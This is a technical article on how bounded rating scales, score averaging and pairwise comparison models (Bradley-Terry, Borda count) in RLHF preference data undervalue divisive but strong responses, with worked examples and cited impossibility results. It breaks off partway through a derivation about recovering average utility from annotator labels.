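# How rating scales and averaging in human feedback treat divisive and unusual model responses

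## What human ratings are and how they train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, shows some of its responses to paid annotators (also called raters), and uses their judgements to make the responses they prefer more likely. Raters often record their judgements on a rating scale, a fixed set of ordered scores such as 1 to 5. Developers then usually combine several raters' judgements into one number or label. Both steps lose information, and may therefore steer the trained model away from responses that some people value highly and others dislike.

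### From a prompt to a trained model

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference data collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In the fine-tuning stage, developers train the raw text predictor on example conversations until it responds to instructions instead of continuing the text.

The next stage needs people to compare the model's responses. *Lecture 2*, from Lambert's course on RLHF, gives a small example. The model is asked to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, and it produces two responses. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and concludes that it is basically just physics. An annotator picks A. This adds one row to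 the dataset, containing the prompt, both responses and the choice.

A language model produces far more responses during training than annotators could read, so developers train a second model to score responses in their place. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs the number. After training on many rows like the one above, it should give A a higher number than B, and its developers hope it also sensibly ranks pairs that no annotator has judged.

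In the last stage the language model writes new responses to the sky prompt and to many others, and the reward model scores each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, and each adjustment a policy update. The score also includes a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model that training started from. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form:

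reward used in training = reward model's score − β × (log-probability of the response under the current model − its log-probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how strict the penalty is. Making a response common incurs a large penalty if the starting model almost never wrote it, whatever raters think of it. The penalty therefore puts some pressure against unusual responses, independent of the ratings, and any test of what ratings do has to account for it.

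Some developers train the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a reward model. One method for doing this, direct preference optimization, is still derived from the same formula for choices that reward models use (given below).

The standard process reduces everything an annotator thought about a response to one number for training the language model. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, that number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

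Outsiders can see little of how the large companies do this. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it. Many teams use judgements from AI systems in place of human ones, and the mix used to train the latest models is unknown. Much of what researchers know about human ratings therefore comes from a few public datasets, most prominently Nvidia's HelpSteer series.

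### Scores and comparisons

An annotator can judge a response in two main ways. The simpler is an absolute score: the annotator reads one response and gives it, say, 4 out of 5. Developers then train the reward model to predict the score, using squared error as the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible):

loss = (s(A) − y)²

Here s(A) is the reward model's number for response A and y is a rater's score. If several raters score the same response, the total loss is the sum of (s(A) − y)² over the raters. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this loss is smallest when s(A) is the mean of their scores. Scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 therefore give a target of 3, and so do four scores of 3. Because minimizing the loss already averages the scores, a developer who feeds in each rater's score separately gets the same target as one who averages them first.

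The other kind of judgement is a pairwise comparison, in which the annotator decides which of two responses is better without scoring either. The standard way of turning comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

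Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing, over all pairs,

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the other response, and about 2.13 when it scores the chosen response 2 points below. In the second case, training changes the scores by a large amount.

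When ten annotators judge one pair and seven pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is log(7/3), or about 0.85. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only through a smaller gap. They add that developers often collapse the split vote into a single majority label before training, which removes even this sign of disagreement.

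Lambert reports that developers mostly train on comparisons and keep absolute scores as supplementary data. But annotators often use a rating scale in comparisons too, to grade how much better one response is. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight points and no tie. Developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training the reward model. People in the field loosely call both the graded comparison and the 1-to-5 score a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the agree-or-disagree survey item in 1932.

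Comparisons and scores each miss something that the other records. In their work on simulated robots, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue that a bare comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either response is good. Scores can be too coarse to capture a preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score two responses from 1 to 5 and then choose between them. The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. But annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

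Wang and colleagues also trained reward models with squared-error and Bradley-Terry losses on matched data. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the best squared-error model scored 93.0 and the plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. A Bradley-Terry version that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. The differences are small, and because every RewardBench item has one designated winner, we can learn little from them about how either loss handles responses that people disagree about.

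### Four things called variance

Discussions of this subject often go wrong over the word "variance", which researchers use for at least four different things.

Raters often disagree about the same response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the individual judgements behind two public datasets to count the pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. These disagreements made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

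Carelessness seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause and concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. That percentage is rough, because their own agreement on the causes was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

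Some of the disagreement between raters could nonetheless come from individual raters being inconsistent over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They picked the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Scores can also change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who judged the overall similarity of two responses on a five-point scale repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases, though the average change was only a third of a point. These are small samples, and neither task was an ordinary judgement of quality. But people who contradict themselves this often will also contradict each other, even if their tastes are identical. Strong opinions look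 steadier than weak ones, which is some reassurance, because strong opinions are the ones at issue here.

A reward model's scores are also uncertain because it learns from limited data. To measure this uncertainty, developers usually train several copies of the scoring part of the model, have each copy score the same response, and take the standard deviation of the scores (*RewardUQ*, 2026). More data should reduce this uncertainty, but it won't reduce real differences in taste. If ten thousand people split evenly over a response, a reward model can estimate their average score with little uncertainty even though they still disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore calculates the two separately, measuring the model's uncertainty across an ensemble of networks and disagreement across annotators.

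Finally, "variance" can mean the variety of a model's responses when it answers the same prompt many times. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models, and in 79% of cases the average similarity within a set was above 0.8 on their measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also pass that threshold, simply because they answer the same prompt. Whatever the size of the effect, variety across a set of responses is different from disagreement among raters about a single response. If every rater slightly preferred the same safe answer, a model could lose its variety without any disagreement.

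### Divisive responses and unusual responses

A divisive response gets widely different ratings from different raters. In this context, "high-variance outputs" should mean divisive responses. An unusual response is unlike what models or people typically write.

One of the disputed MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues reproduce responds to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and includes a numbered list of factors, while the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. The long response is divisive without being unusual, because annotators disagreed over whether it was the better answer even though it is very ordinary chatbot prose.

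Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors about time from 15 models. Of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river and 2.9% compared it to a glacier. The glacier metaphor is unusual, but that is not evidence that raters would disagree about it. They might all like it or all be indifferent to it.

Some responses are surely both divisive and unusual, which is probably why people confuse the two, but training can discourage them for different reasons. The penalty for drifting from the starting model affects rare responses, whether or not people disagree about them. Some developers also lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain, which is likely to affect responses unlike anything in its training data. So if a trained model avoids an unusual topic such as glaciers, the rating scale may not be the cause.

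### The claim in three parts

The worry about ratings is really three suspicions, and they need separate evidence.

Before choosing a score, each rater has a latent opinion, which is how good they find the response on an imagined scale without limits. If the real scale stops at 5, someone who thinks a response is far better than anything else they have read can still only give it a 5, so the average of the recorded scores may not match the average of the latent opinions. This could happen even if averaging were the right method and developers kept every item in the dataset.

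Averaging can also hide a minority's enthusiasm, even when scores match the raters' latent opinions exactly and the developer discards nothing. Suppose three of ten raters find a response excellent and give it 5, while seven find it rather poor and give it 2. Its average is 2.9, so it loses to a response that all ten consider a plain 3. Whether that is a fault depends partly on one's values, since anyone who wants the highest average approval will think the right response won. A longer scale would not settle the matter, because it depends on which aggregation rule one should use to turn many raters' judgements of one response into a single number or ranking.

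Data cleaning may also remove disputed items before training begins. Wang and colleagues, for instance, dropped pairs on which even the three closest judgements lay more than two points apart. Even with a scale of unlimited length and a perfect aggregation rule, a reward model would learn nothing directly from the deleted pairs. It would have to estimate scores for similar responses from the less disputed pairs that remained, and it is not obvious in advance whether those estimates would be too low or too high.

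## What a bounded scale does to the average rating of a divisive response

We can partly work out by arithmetic whether the ends of a rating scale lower the average rating of a divisive response, but we need a model of how raters turn latent opinions into scores. The usual choice is the ordered-probit model, which assumes that latent opinions of a response follow a bell curve and that fixed thresholds divide the curve into scores. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, use it for ratings of machine-written text.

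### From opinions to an average score

On a 1-to-5 scale with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, someone with a latent opinion of 3.8 gives the response a 4. Someone at 4.6 and someone at 9 both give it a 5.

Each score equals 1 plus the number of thresholds that the opinion exceeds. The average score is therefore 1 plus the share of raters above 1.5, plus the share above 2.5, and so on. If opinions have mean μ and standard deviation σ (the "spread" from here on), the share above a threshold t is Φ((μ − t)/σ), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. So

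average score = 1 + Φ((μ − 1.5)/σ) + Φ((μ − 2.5)/σ) + Φ((μ − 3.5)/σ) + Φ((μ − 4.5)/σ)

Suppose raters largely agree about one response, and their latent opinions of it have a mean of 4.0 and a spread of 0.5. Their opinions of a second, divisive response have a higher mean, 4.3, but a spread of 2. The four Φ terms for the divisive response are 0.919, 0.816, 0.655 and 0.460, so its average rating is about 3.85. The first response has a higher average rating, about 4.00, despite its lower mean latent opinion.

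| | Consensual response | Divisive response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latent opinion | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Spread of latent opinion | 0.5 | 2 |
| Raters giving 5 | 16% | 46% |
| Raters giving 4 | 68% | 20% |
| Raters giving 3 | 16% | 16% |
| Raters giving 2 | under 1% | 10% |
| Raters giving 1 | under 1% | 8% |
| Average score | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The divisive response gets nearly three times as many 5s as the other response but has a lower average rating. About 27% of its raters hold an opinion above 5.5. Those opinions average about 6.7, but the dataset records them all as 5s. Only about 3% of raters fall below 0.5, so raising their ratings to the bottom of the scale offsets very little of the loss at the top.

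The reversal happens only when raters disagree a lot. If the underlying mean stays at 4.3, a spread of 1 gives an average rating of about 4.17, and the divisive response gets the lower average only once the spread passes roughly 1.5. Such reversals are familiar in psychology, and *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) illustrates one.

### Bad divisive responses gain

Near the bottom of the scale, the bound instead raises a divisive response's average, because raters who hate the response can't go below 1 to show how much. A divisive response with a mean opinion of 1.7 and a spread of 2 averages about 2.15, which is higher than the average of about 2.00 for a consensual response with a mean opinion of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5.

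So the limits pull average ratings toward the middle of the scale, and the effect grows as opinions spread out. When the mean opinion is exactly 3, the effects of the two limits cancel. The next table gives the mean opinion that a response with a spread of 2 needs to tie with a consensual one.

| Consensual response's mean opinion | Its average score | Mean opinion a divisive response needs to tie | Difference |
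|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.44 | −0.56 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.74 | +0.24 |
| 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.56 | +0.56 |
| 4.5 | 4.48 | 5.59 | +1.09 |

Bounded rating scales lower the average rating of good divisive responses and raise that of bad ones. These errors don't cancel in training, because training favors the highest-rated responses. A bad response that rises from 1.7 to 2.15 still loses to any decent one, while a good response that drops from 4.3 to 3.85 can lose to its closest competitors. The penalty for good divisive responses also grows as competing responses improve, so it should matter more for a model whose responses are already good.

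Training can turn a small gap in reward into a large gap in behaviour. With the drift penalty described earlier, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). If the reward is the average score and β is 0.05, a gap of 0.15 multiplies the odds by e^3, or about 20, so two responses that began equally likely end up at roughly 95% and 5%. Developers rescale rewards, so the exact figures mean little. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise warns that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when the language model is optimized against it.

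The inflated scores of divisive bad responses might still affect good responses indirectly. A reward model trained on those scores could also raise its scores for good responses that share whatever made the bad ones divisive. The ordered-probit model can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Finer scores do not remove the limits

A common complaint about five-point scales is that they are coarse, meaning that too many different opinions get the same score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that coarseness alone can reverse a preference. Suppose raters round every opinion up to the next whole number. A response that everyone puts at 3.9 gets a 4. A response that half the raters put at 3.1 and half at 4.1 averages 4.5, although its mean opinion is only 3.6. Such reversals can happen only when the two mean opinions are less than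 one point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that gaps this small are common in practice, because most new systems improve only slightly on the previous best.

Rounding can favour either a divisive or a consensual response, though, depending on which has opinions just above a threshold. Its effect also tends to average out once opinions spread over more than one score. In the ordered-probit example, a mean opinion of 4.25 with a spread of only 0.5 gives an average rating of 4.24.

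Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which address rounding. We can check whether these scales also address the limits by comparing the same two responses in several rating formats.

| Format | Consensual response | Divisive response |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores, 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Slider from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Slider from 0.5 to 5.5 | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| Seven scores covering the same range as the original five | 4.00 | 3.89 |
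| The original five scores plus a 6 and a 7 | 4.00 | 4.26 |
| No limits | 4.00 | 4.30 |

A slider that stops at 1 and 5 changes almost nothing. A slider from 0.5 to 5.5 helps more, but only because it adds half a point at each end, and the divisive response still narrowly loses. Adding two scores at the top of the scale restores the right order and recovers nearly all of the lost average.

That last result assumes that raters use 1 to 5 exactly as before and keep 6 and 7 for opinions that used to be off the scale. If they instead spread the old range across all seven points, the row with 3.89 applies. The wording of the scale can affect which of these happens. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) labelled the ends of a 0-to-100 well-being slider "Lowest level possible" and "Highest level possible" so that fewer people would reach them (*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported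 Well-Being*).

Raters may also stretch an ordinary scale without being told to. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that people who want to be understood will treat the ends of a scale as the realistic limits of what they are rating, because others are most likely to read the scale that way. If annotators do this, a 5 means the best response one could realistically expect, few opinions lie above it, and the problem is smaller than the worked example suggests.

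I find this more convincing for happiness than for chatbot responses.

 

Adults know from long experience how happy people get, but an annotator may give one response a 5 in the morning and read a far better one in the afternoon. Stretching the five scores over a wider range also makes them coarser.

Treating the scores more carefully in training doesn't necessarily help either. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on feedback labels from 1 to 4 with ordinal regression, which uses the order of the labels without assuming equal steps between them. But its final reward is the expected label, which can never exceed 4. A developer could instead use an estimate of the mean latent opinion as the reward. Howcroft and Rieser's simulations suggest that ordered-probit models extract more information from the same ratings. Analysing 50 texts this way gave about as much power to detect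 a difference between two systems as analysing 100 texts with ordinary averages. However, their version fixes the spread of the latent variable at 1. Correcting the penalty on divisive responses would require estimating a separate spread for each response, and three to five ratings are very few for that.

### A high average leaves little room for dissent

One consequence of the limits doesn't depend on bell curves, thresholds or latent opinions. Every score r on a 1-to-5 scale satisfies (5 − r)(r − 1) ≥ 0. Averaging this over all raters and rearranging gives, for a mean score m,

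variance of the scores ≤ (5 − m)(m − 1)

At a mean of 3, the variance can be as high as 4, when half the raters give 1 and half give 5. At a mean of 4 the maximum is 3, and at 4.8 it is 0.76.

The share of very low ratings shrinks in the same way. A rating of 1 lies four points below the top, and a mean of 4.8 lies 0.2 below it, so at most 0.2/4, or 5%, of the ratings can be 1s. With no upper limit, the mean could still be 4.8 if 30% of raters gave a 1, as long as the others averaged about 6.4.

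Real datasets are labeled by small panels, so a single low rating sharply limits the average. If one of five annotators gives a 1, the average can't be higher than 4.2, even if the other four give 5s. An average of 4.8 from five annotators requires four 5s and a 4. A developer who keeps only responses with very high averages is therefore also selecting for agreement among annotators, perhaps without meaning to.

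### Spread that does not come from taste

The worked example assumes that all of the spread comes from real differences of opinion. Some of it probably has other causes, which weakens the case against the scale more than one might expect.

People use scales differently even when they see the same thing. Benjamin and colleagues measured this by giving about 3,350 online workers questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Some people gave higher numbers throughout, and some used more of the scale. Adjusting for these habits and for response errors cut the variance of reported well-being by more than half.

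Suppose that half of the divisive response's variance of 4 comes from habits and errors of this kind. Raters would bring the same habits to the consensual response, so its variance should also rise by 2, from 0.25 to 2.25. Its average then falls from 4.00 to about 3.79, while the divisive response stays at 3.85, so the reversal disappears. A response is at a disadvantage only if its ratings are more spread out than another's, and careless or idiosyncratic scoring reduces that difference by widening the spread of ratings for every response.

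The same calculation qualifies an argument by Plant, who compares raters to badly made thermometers whose random errors cancel out in a large enough sample. Near the end of a scale, the errors don't fully cancel no matter how many ratings are collected, because errors that would take a score above 5 disappear while errors in the other direction remain.

Some annotators may have no opinion to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that people partly construct while answering, and some reflect no preference at all. If an annotator with no preference gives a response a 2, the rating adds to the measured disagreement, but the scale has not hidden any enthusiasm in that case.

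The thresholds also don't have to be evenly spaced. According to McGill University's *Boundedness and Ordinal Resolution Bias*, ordered-probit estimates for life satisfaction typically place them closer together near the middle and further apart near the ends. Moving the outer thresholds in the example from 1.5 and 4.5 to 1 and 5 gives average ratings of about 3.86 for the consensual response and 3.79 for the divisive one. The order is still wrong, but the gap is about half as large.

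### Comparing opinions between people

In the example, the divisive response counts as better because its mean latent opinion is 4.3. The main objection is that no such mean exists. There is no unit for how good a response seems, so adding one person's 7 to another's 2 may not be meaningful.

The usual reason for adding people's utilities is a 1955 theorem by the economist Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose that each person's choices between gambles, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of rationality. Suppose also that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. The theorem gives a developer a reason to maximize the sum, but no way to put different people's utilities into the same unit.

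Annotators who use the same rating form don't necessarily rate in the same unit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that on a 0-to-100 scale, one annotator might stay between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100. They extend an earlier proof to show that averaging is justified if all annotators agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same values. Reference translations might achieve this for machine translation, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think it can't be done for stories and open-ended conversation, where responses can be good in many ways.

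Even if everyone shared one latent scale, its steps might not be equal. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that standard methods can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups have exactly equal variances. If the variances differ, stretching the latent scale can reverse the answer. The same problem applies to comparing a divisive response with one that raters agree on, because their ratings differ in variance by definition.

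The worked example has this weakness. If each extra point of latent opinion is worth about 15% less than the point before it, the two responses are equally good. If the value falls faster than that, the consensual response is better, and the five-point scale ranked them correctly.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) used four methods to test how unequal the steps between scores are, with 1,268 people in the UK. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and later reported it in feet and inches. In another, they used sliders to show how far apart the scores felt. On a measure where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that the whole scale is a single jump, the estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. Kaiser and Lepinteur reasonably call this mild, but mild inequality is enough to overturn the example's result, because a 15% decline in step size per point comes to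 only about 0.06 on an eleven-point scale like theirs. The inequality would have to run in the right direction, though, and their methods disagreed about the direction. When they asked some people to treat the scale as linear and compared the answers, the steps seemed larger between low scores than between high ones, which would favour the consensual response. In the height test, the steps were larger at the top of the scale, which would favour the divisive one.

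Other evidence also suggests that ratings contain information about how strongly people feel. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys of roughly 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia. The less satisfied people said they were with their home, partner or job, the more likely they were to leave it the following year. The relationship was close to a straight line, and it looked much the same between people as within the same person over time. One person's 3 therefore probably has something in common with another's. But the study doesn't show that scores for chatbot responses are comparable to within a few tenths of a point, which is the precision the example needs.

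A better reply to the objection is that it also applies to the average of recorded scores. A developer who averages those scores has already assumed that a 4 means about the same from everyone and that the steps on the scale are about equal. If those assumptions are true, the scale's limits caused an error by producing 3.85 instead of 4.30. If they are false, the recorded 3.85 is no more meaningful than the latent 4.30. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the divisive response deserved to win, but it doesn't justify the average that made it lose. Pairwise comparisons don't need a common unit within each judgement, though they lose strength of opinion in a different way.

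Using the median avoids part of the problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that stretching the scale doesn't change rankings by median, as long as it keeps opinions in order and is the same for everyone. The divisive response has the higher median opinion, 4.3 against 4.0, but on the five-point form both responses have a median score of 4.

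## Why pairwise comparisons also underweight extreme opinions

A pairwise comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly, so someone who slightly prefers A and someone who is delighted by A each add one vote for A. Comparisons have no top score, so a rater who finds one response far better than the rest can prefer it to every competitor. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that comparisons are also often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores. Graded comparisons recover some of the difference in strength, but they bring back a scale with a highest grade.

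### Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) consider a developer who pools comparisons from raters with different utilities (the paper's term for latent opinions) and fits one Bradley-Terry score to each response. They prove that these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count (Theorem 3.1). A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other responses in the pool.

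The proof is short. Write p(A, B) for the share of raters who prefer A to B. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to s(A) to zero gives

sum over B of 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))) = sum over B of p(A, B)

The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for A against the other responses, and the right side adds up A's actual win rates against them. The predicted total rises with s(A), so a response that wins more often needs a higher score.

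The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and have to generalize, so the Borda count only approximates what they learn. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the choices.

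Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which the Borda count departs from both average utility and majority opinion.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2 for everyone |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Wins against A | | 40% | 40% |
| Wins against B | 60% | | 10% |
| Wins against C | 60% | 90% | |
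| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Response A has more than twice the average utility of B, and most raters prefer it to B. A still scores lower, because 40% of raters rank it last, while B beats C in almost every comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as favouring widely acceptable responses over strongly supported ones.

Collapsing each split vote into a majority label before training would make A the winner instead, because it beats both of the others by majority. The same survey identifies this method as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Majority labels therefore help a divisive response that most people love, but not one that only a minority loves.

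### When comparisons get the average right

Pairwise comparisons do recover the order of average utilities when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, given a mild technical condition (Siththaranjan and colleagues, Theorem 3.2). Ordinary carelessness might produce deviations like these, but a divisive response doesn't meet the condition because its ratings are more spread out than those of its competitors.

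In the ordered-probit example, the consensual response has a mean of 4.0 and a spread of 0.5, while the divisive response has a mean of 4.3 and a spread of 2. If a rater's opinions of the two are independent, about 56% of raters prefer the divisive response, so a direct comparison gets the order right where the five-point scale got it wrong. This happens because the opinions follow bell curves, which are symmetric. *The Sign Estimator* proves that if opinions vary symmetrically around their averages, the majority in each pair favours the response with the higher average.

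A response's Borda count also depends on the other responses in the pool. If the developer adds a third response with a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5, the consensual response beats it 92% of the time and the divisive response beats it 74% of the time. The consensual response then gets the higher score, with an average win rate of about 68% against 65% for the divisive one. If the third response instead has a mean of 5, the divisive response is far ahead, with an average of about 46% against 26%.

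Pairwise comparisons thus tend to underrate a divisive response that is better than its competitors and overrate one that is worse, much as a bounded rating scale does. The middle of a rating scale is fixed, but in pairwise comparisons it depends on the pool of responses, so it rises as a developer keeps sampling new responses from an improving model.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the pool of options being compared affects the ranking. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer option, then varied how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons. The Borda ranking could change in 306 questions, and the top option could change in 136. Survey answers are not chatbot responses, but the results show that this sensitivity isn't limited to contrived examples.

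### Each opinion becomes a percentile

Proposition 3.5 of Siththaranjan and colleagues explains where strong opinions go. It rewrites the Borda count as an average over raters:

Borda count of A = average over raters of F(rater's utility for A)

Here F is the share of responses in the pool that the rater values less than A, with ties counting as half. F is therefore A's percentile for that rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Borda count averages these percentiles across raters.

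If a rater's utilities for the pool follow a bell curve, F is S-shaped. Moving a response from the rater's average to one standard deviation above it raises the percentile from 50 to 84, but moving it from two standard deviations above to three raises the percentile only from about 97.7 to 99.9. Comparisons therefore have a ceiling, because a rater can prefer a response to at most 100% of the alternatives.

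Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in a synthetic case simple enough to solve by hand. Each option is a number a, and the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every rater gets utility a from an option below 0.8. Half the raters get 2a from an option at 0.8 or above, and the other half get nothing. Average utility is therefore a for every option, but raters disagree only about the options at 0.8 or above.

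Take the divisive option at 0.9. Its fans value it at 1.8, which is more than they get from any option below 0.9, so they put it at percentile 0.9. Its other raters value it at 0. They prefer every option below 0.8 to it, and they are indifferent between it and the remaining fifth of the options, which also give them 0. Counting those ties as half gives a percentile of 0.1. The Borda count is

(0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5

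Now take the consensual option at 0.4. The fans of divisive options prefer it to the 40% of options below it, which gives a percentile of 0.4. The other raters also prefer it to the fifth of options that give them nothing, which gives 0.6. Its Borda count is

(0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5

So an option with an average utility of 0.9 ties with one at 0.4, and every consensus option between 0.4 and 0.8 ranks above both. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a utility model on simulated comparisons, its scores closely followed the Borda count and diverged from average utility. A developer who maximized those scores would choose an option with an average utility just below 0.8, even though another option averages 1.

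A slider from 0 to 1 would also do badly here. Fans of the 0.9 option could give it at most 1 and the others would give it 0, so it would tie with a consensus option at 0.5. Pairwise comparisons penalize the 0.9 option slightly more. A slider from 0 to 2 would recover the averages exactly if raters used it as intended.

The loss can also be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader judging summaries. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short summaries, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet medium summaries get the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

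But if choices are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others and scores just 0.013 higher. If readers always choose the summary they prefer, it wins two thirds of them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the training loss can produce models that feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety tuning. The summary example makes that plausible, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how consistently people choose.

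*The Sign Estimator* reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing how much each rater influences the fitted scores. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, Bradley-Terry fitting weights each rater's preferences by the variance of that rater's choices, P(1 − P), averaged over pairs, where P is the probability that the rater chooses response A over response B. The weight on a pair is 0.25 for a rater who would choose A half the time and about 0.01 for one who would choose A 99% of the time. The weight falls faster than strength of preference rises, so a rater's influence approaches zero as their preferences get stronger.

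### Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility

A better formula for turning votes into scores would not generally fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value response B at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Half of each population chooses B, so the comparison data are identical even though B should rank above A in the first population and below it in the second.

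This proof assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If choices are noisy, people express strong preferences more consistently than weak ones, so the votes contain some information about strength. But Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of people, the ranking by average utility still can't be learned from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of choice.

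For example, a 73% win rate for A could mean that everyone favours A by 1 point, or that half the population favours A by 10 points and the other half favours B by 0.15. A's average advantage is 1 point in the first case and about 4.9 in the second.

*The Sign Estimator* avoids the impossibility by assuming that opinions are symmetric around their average. This excludes some of the most relevant cases, such as a response that a few people love and everyone else mildly dislikes.

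Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from one annotator let a developer estimate how much preferences vary, and then partly correct for it. If a representative of every type judges every pair, exact recovery becomes possible, but in an unexpected way. Their method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

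P(all prefer A) / P(all prefer B) = e^(sum of the types' utility differences between A and B)

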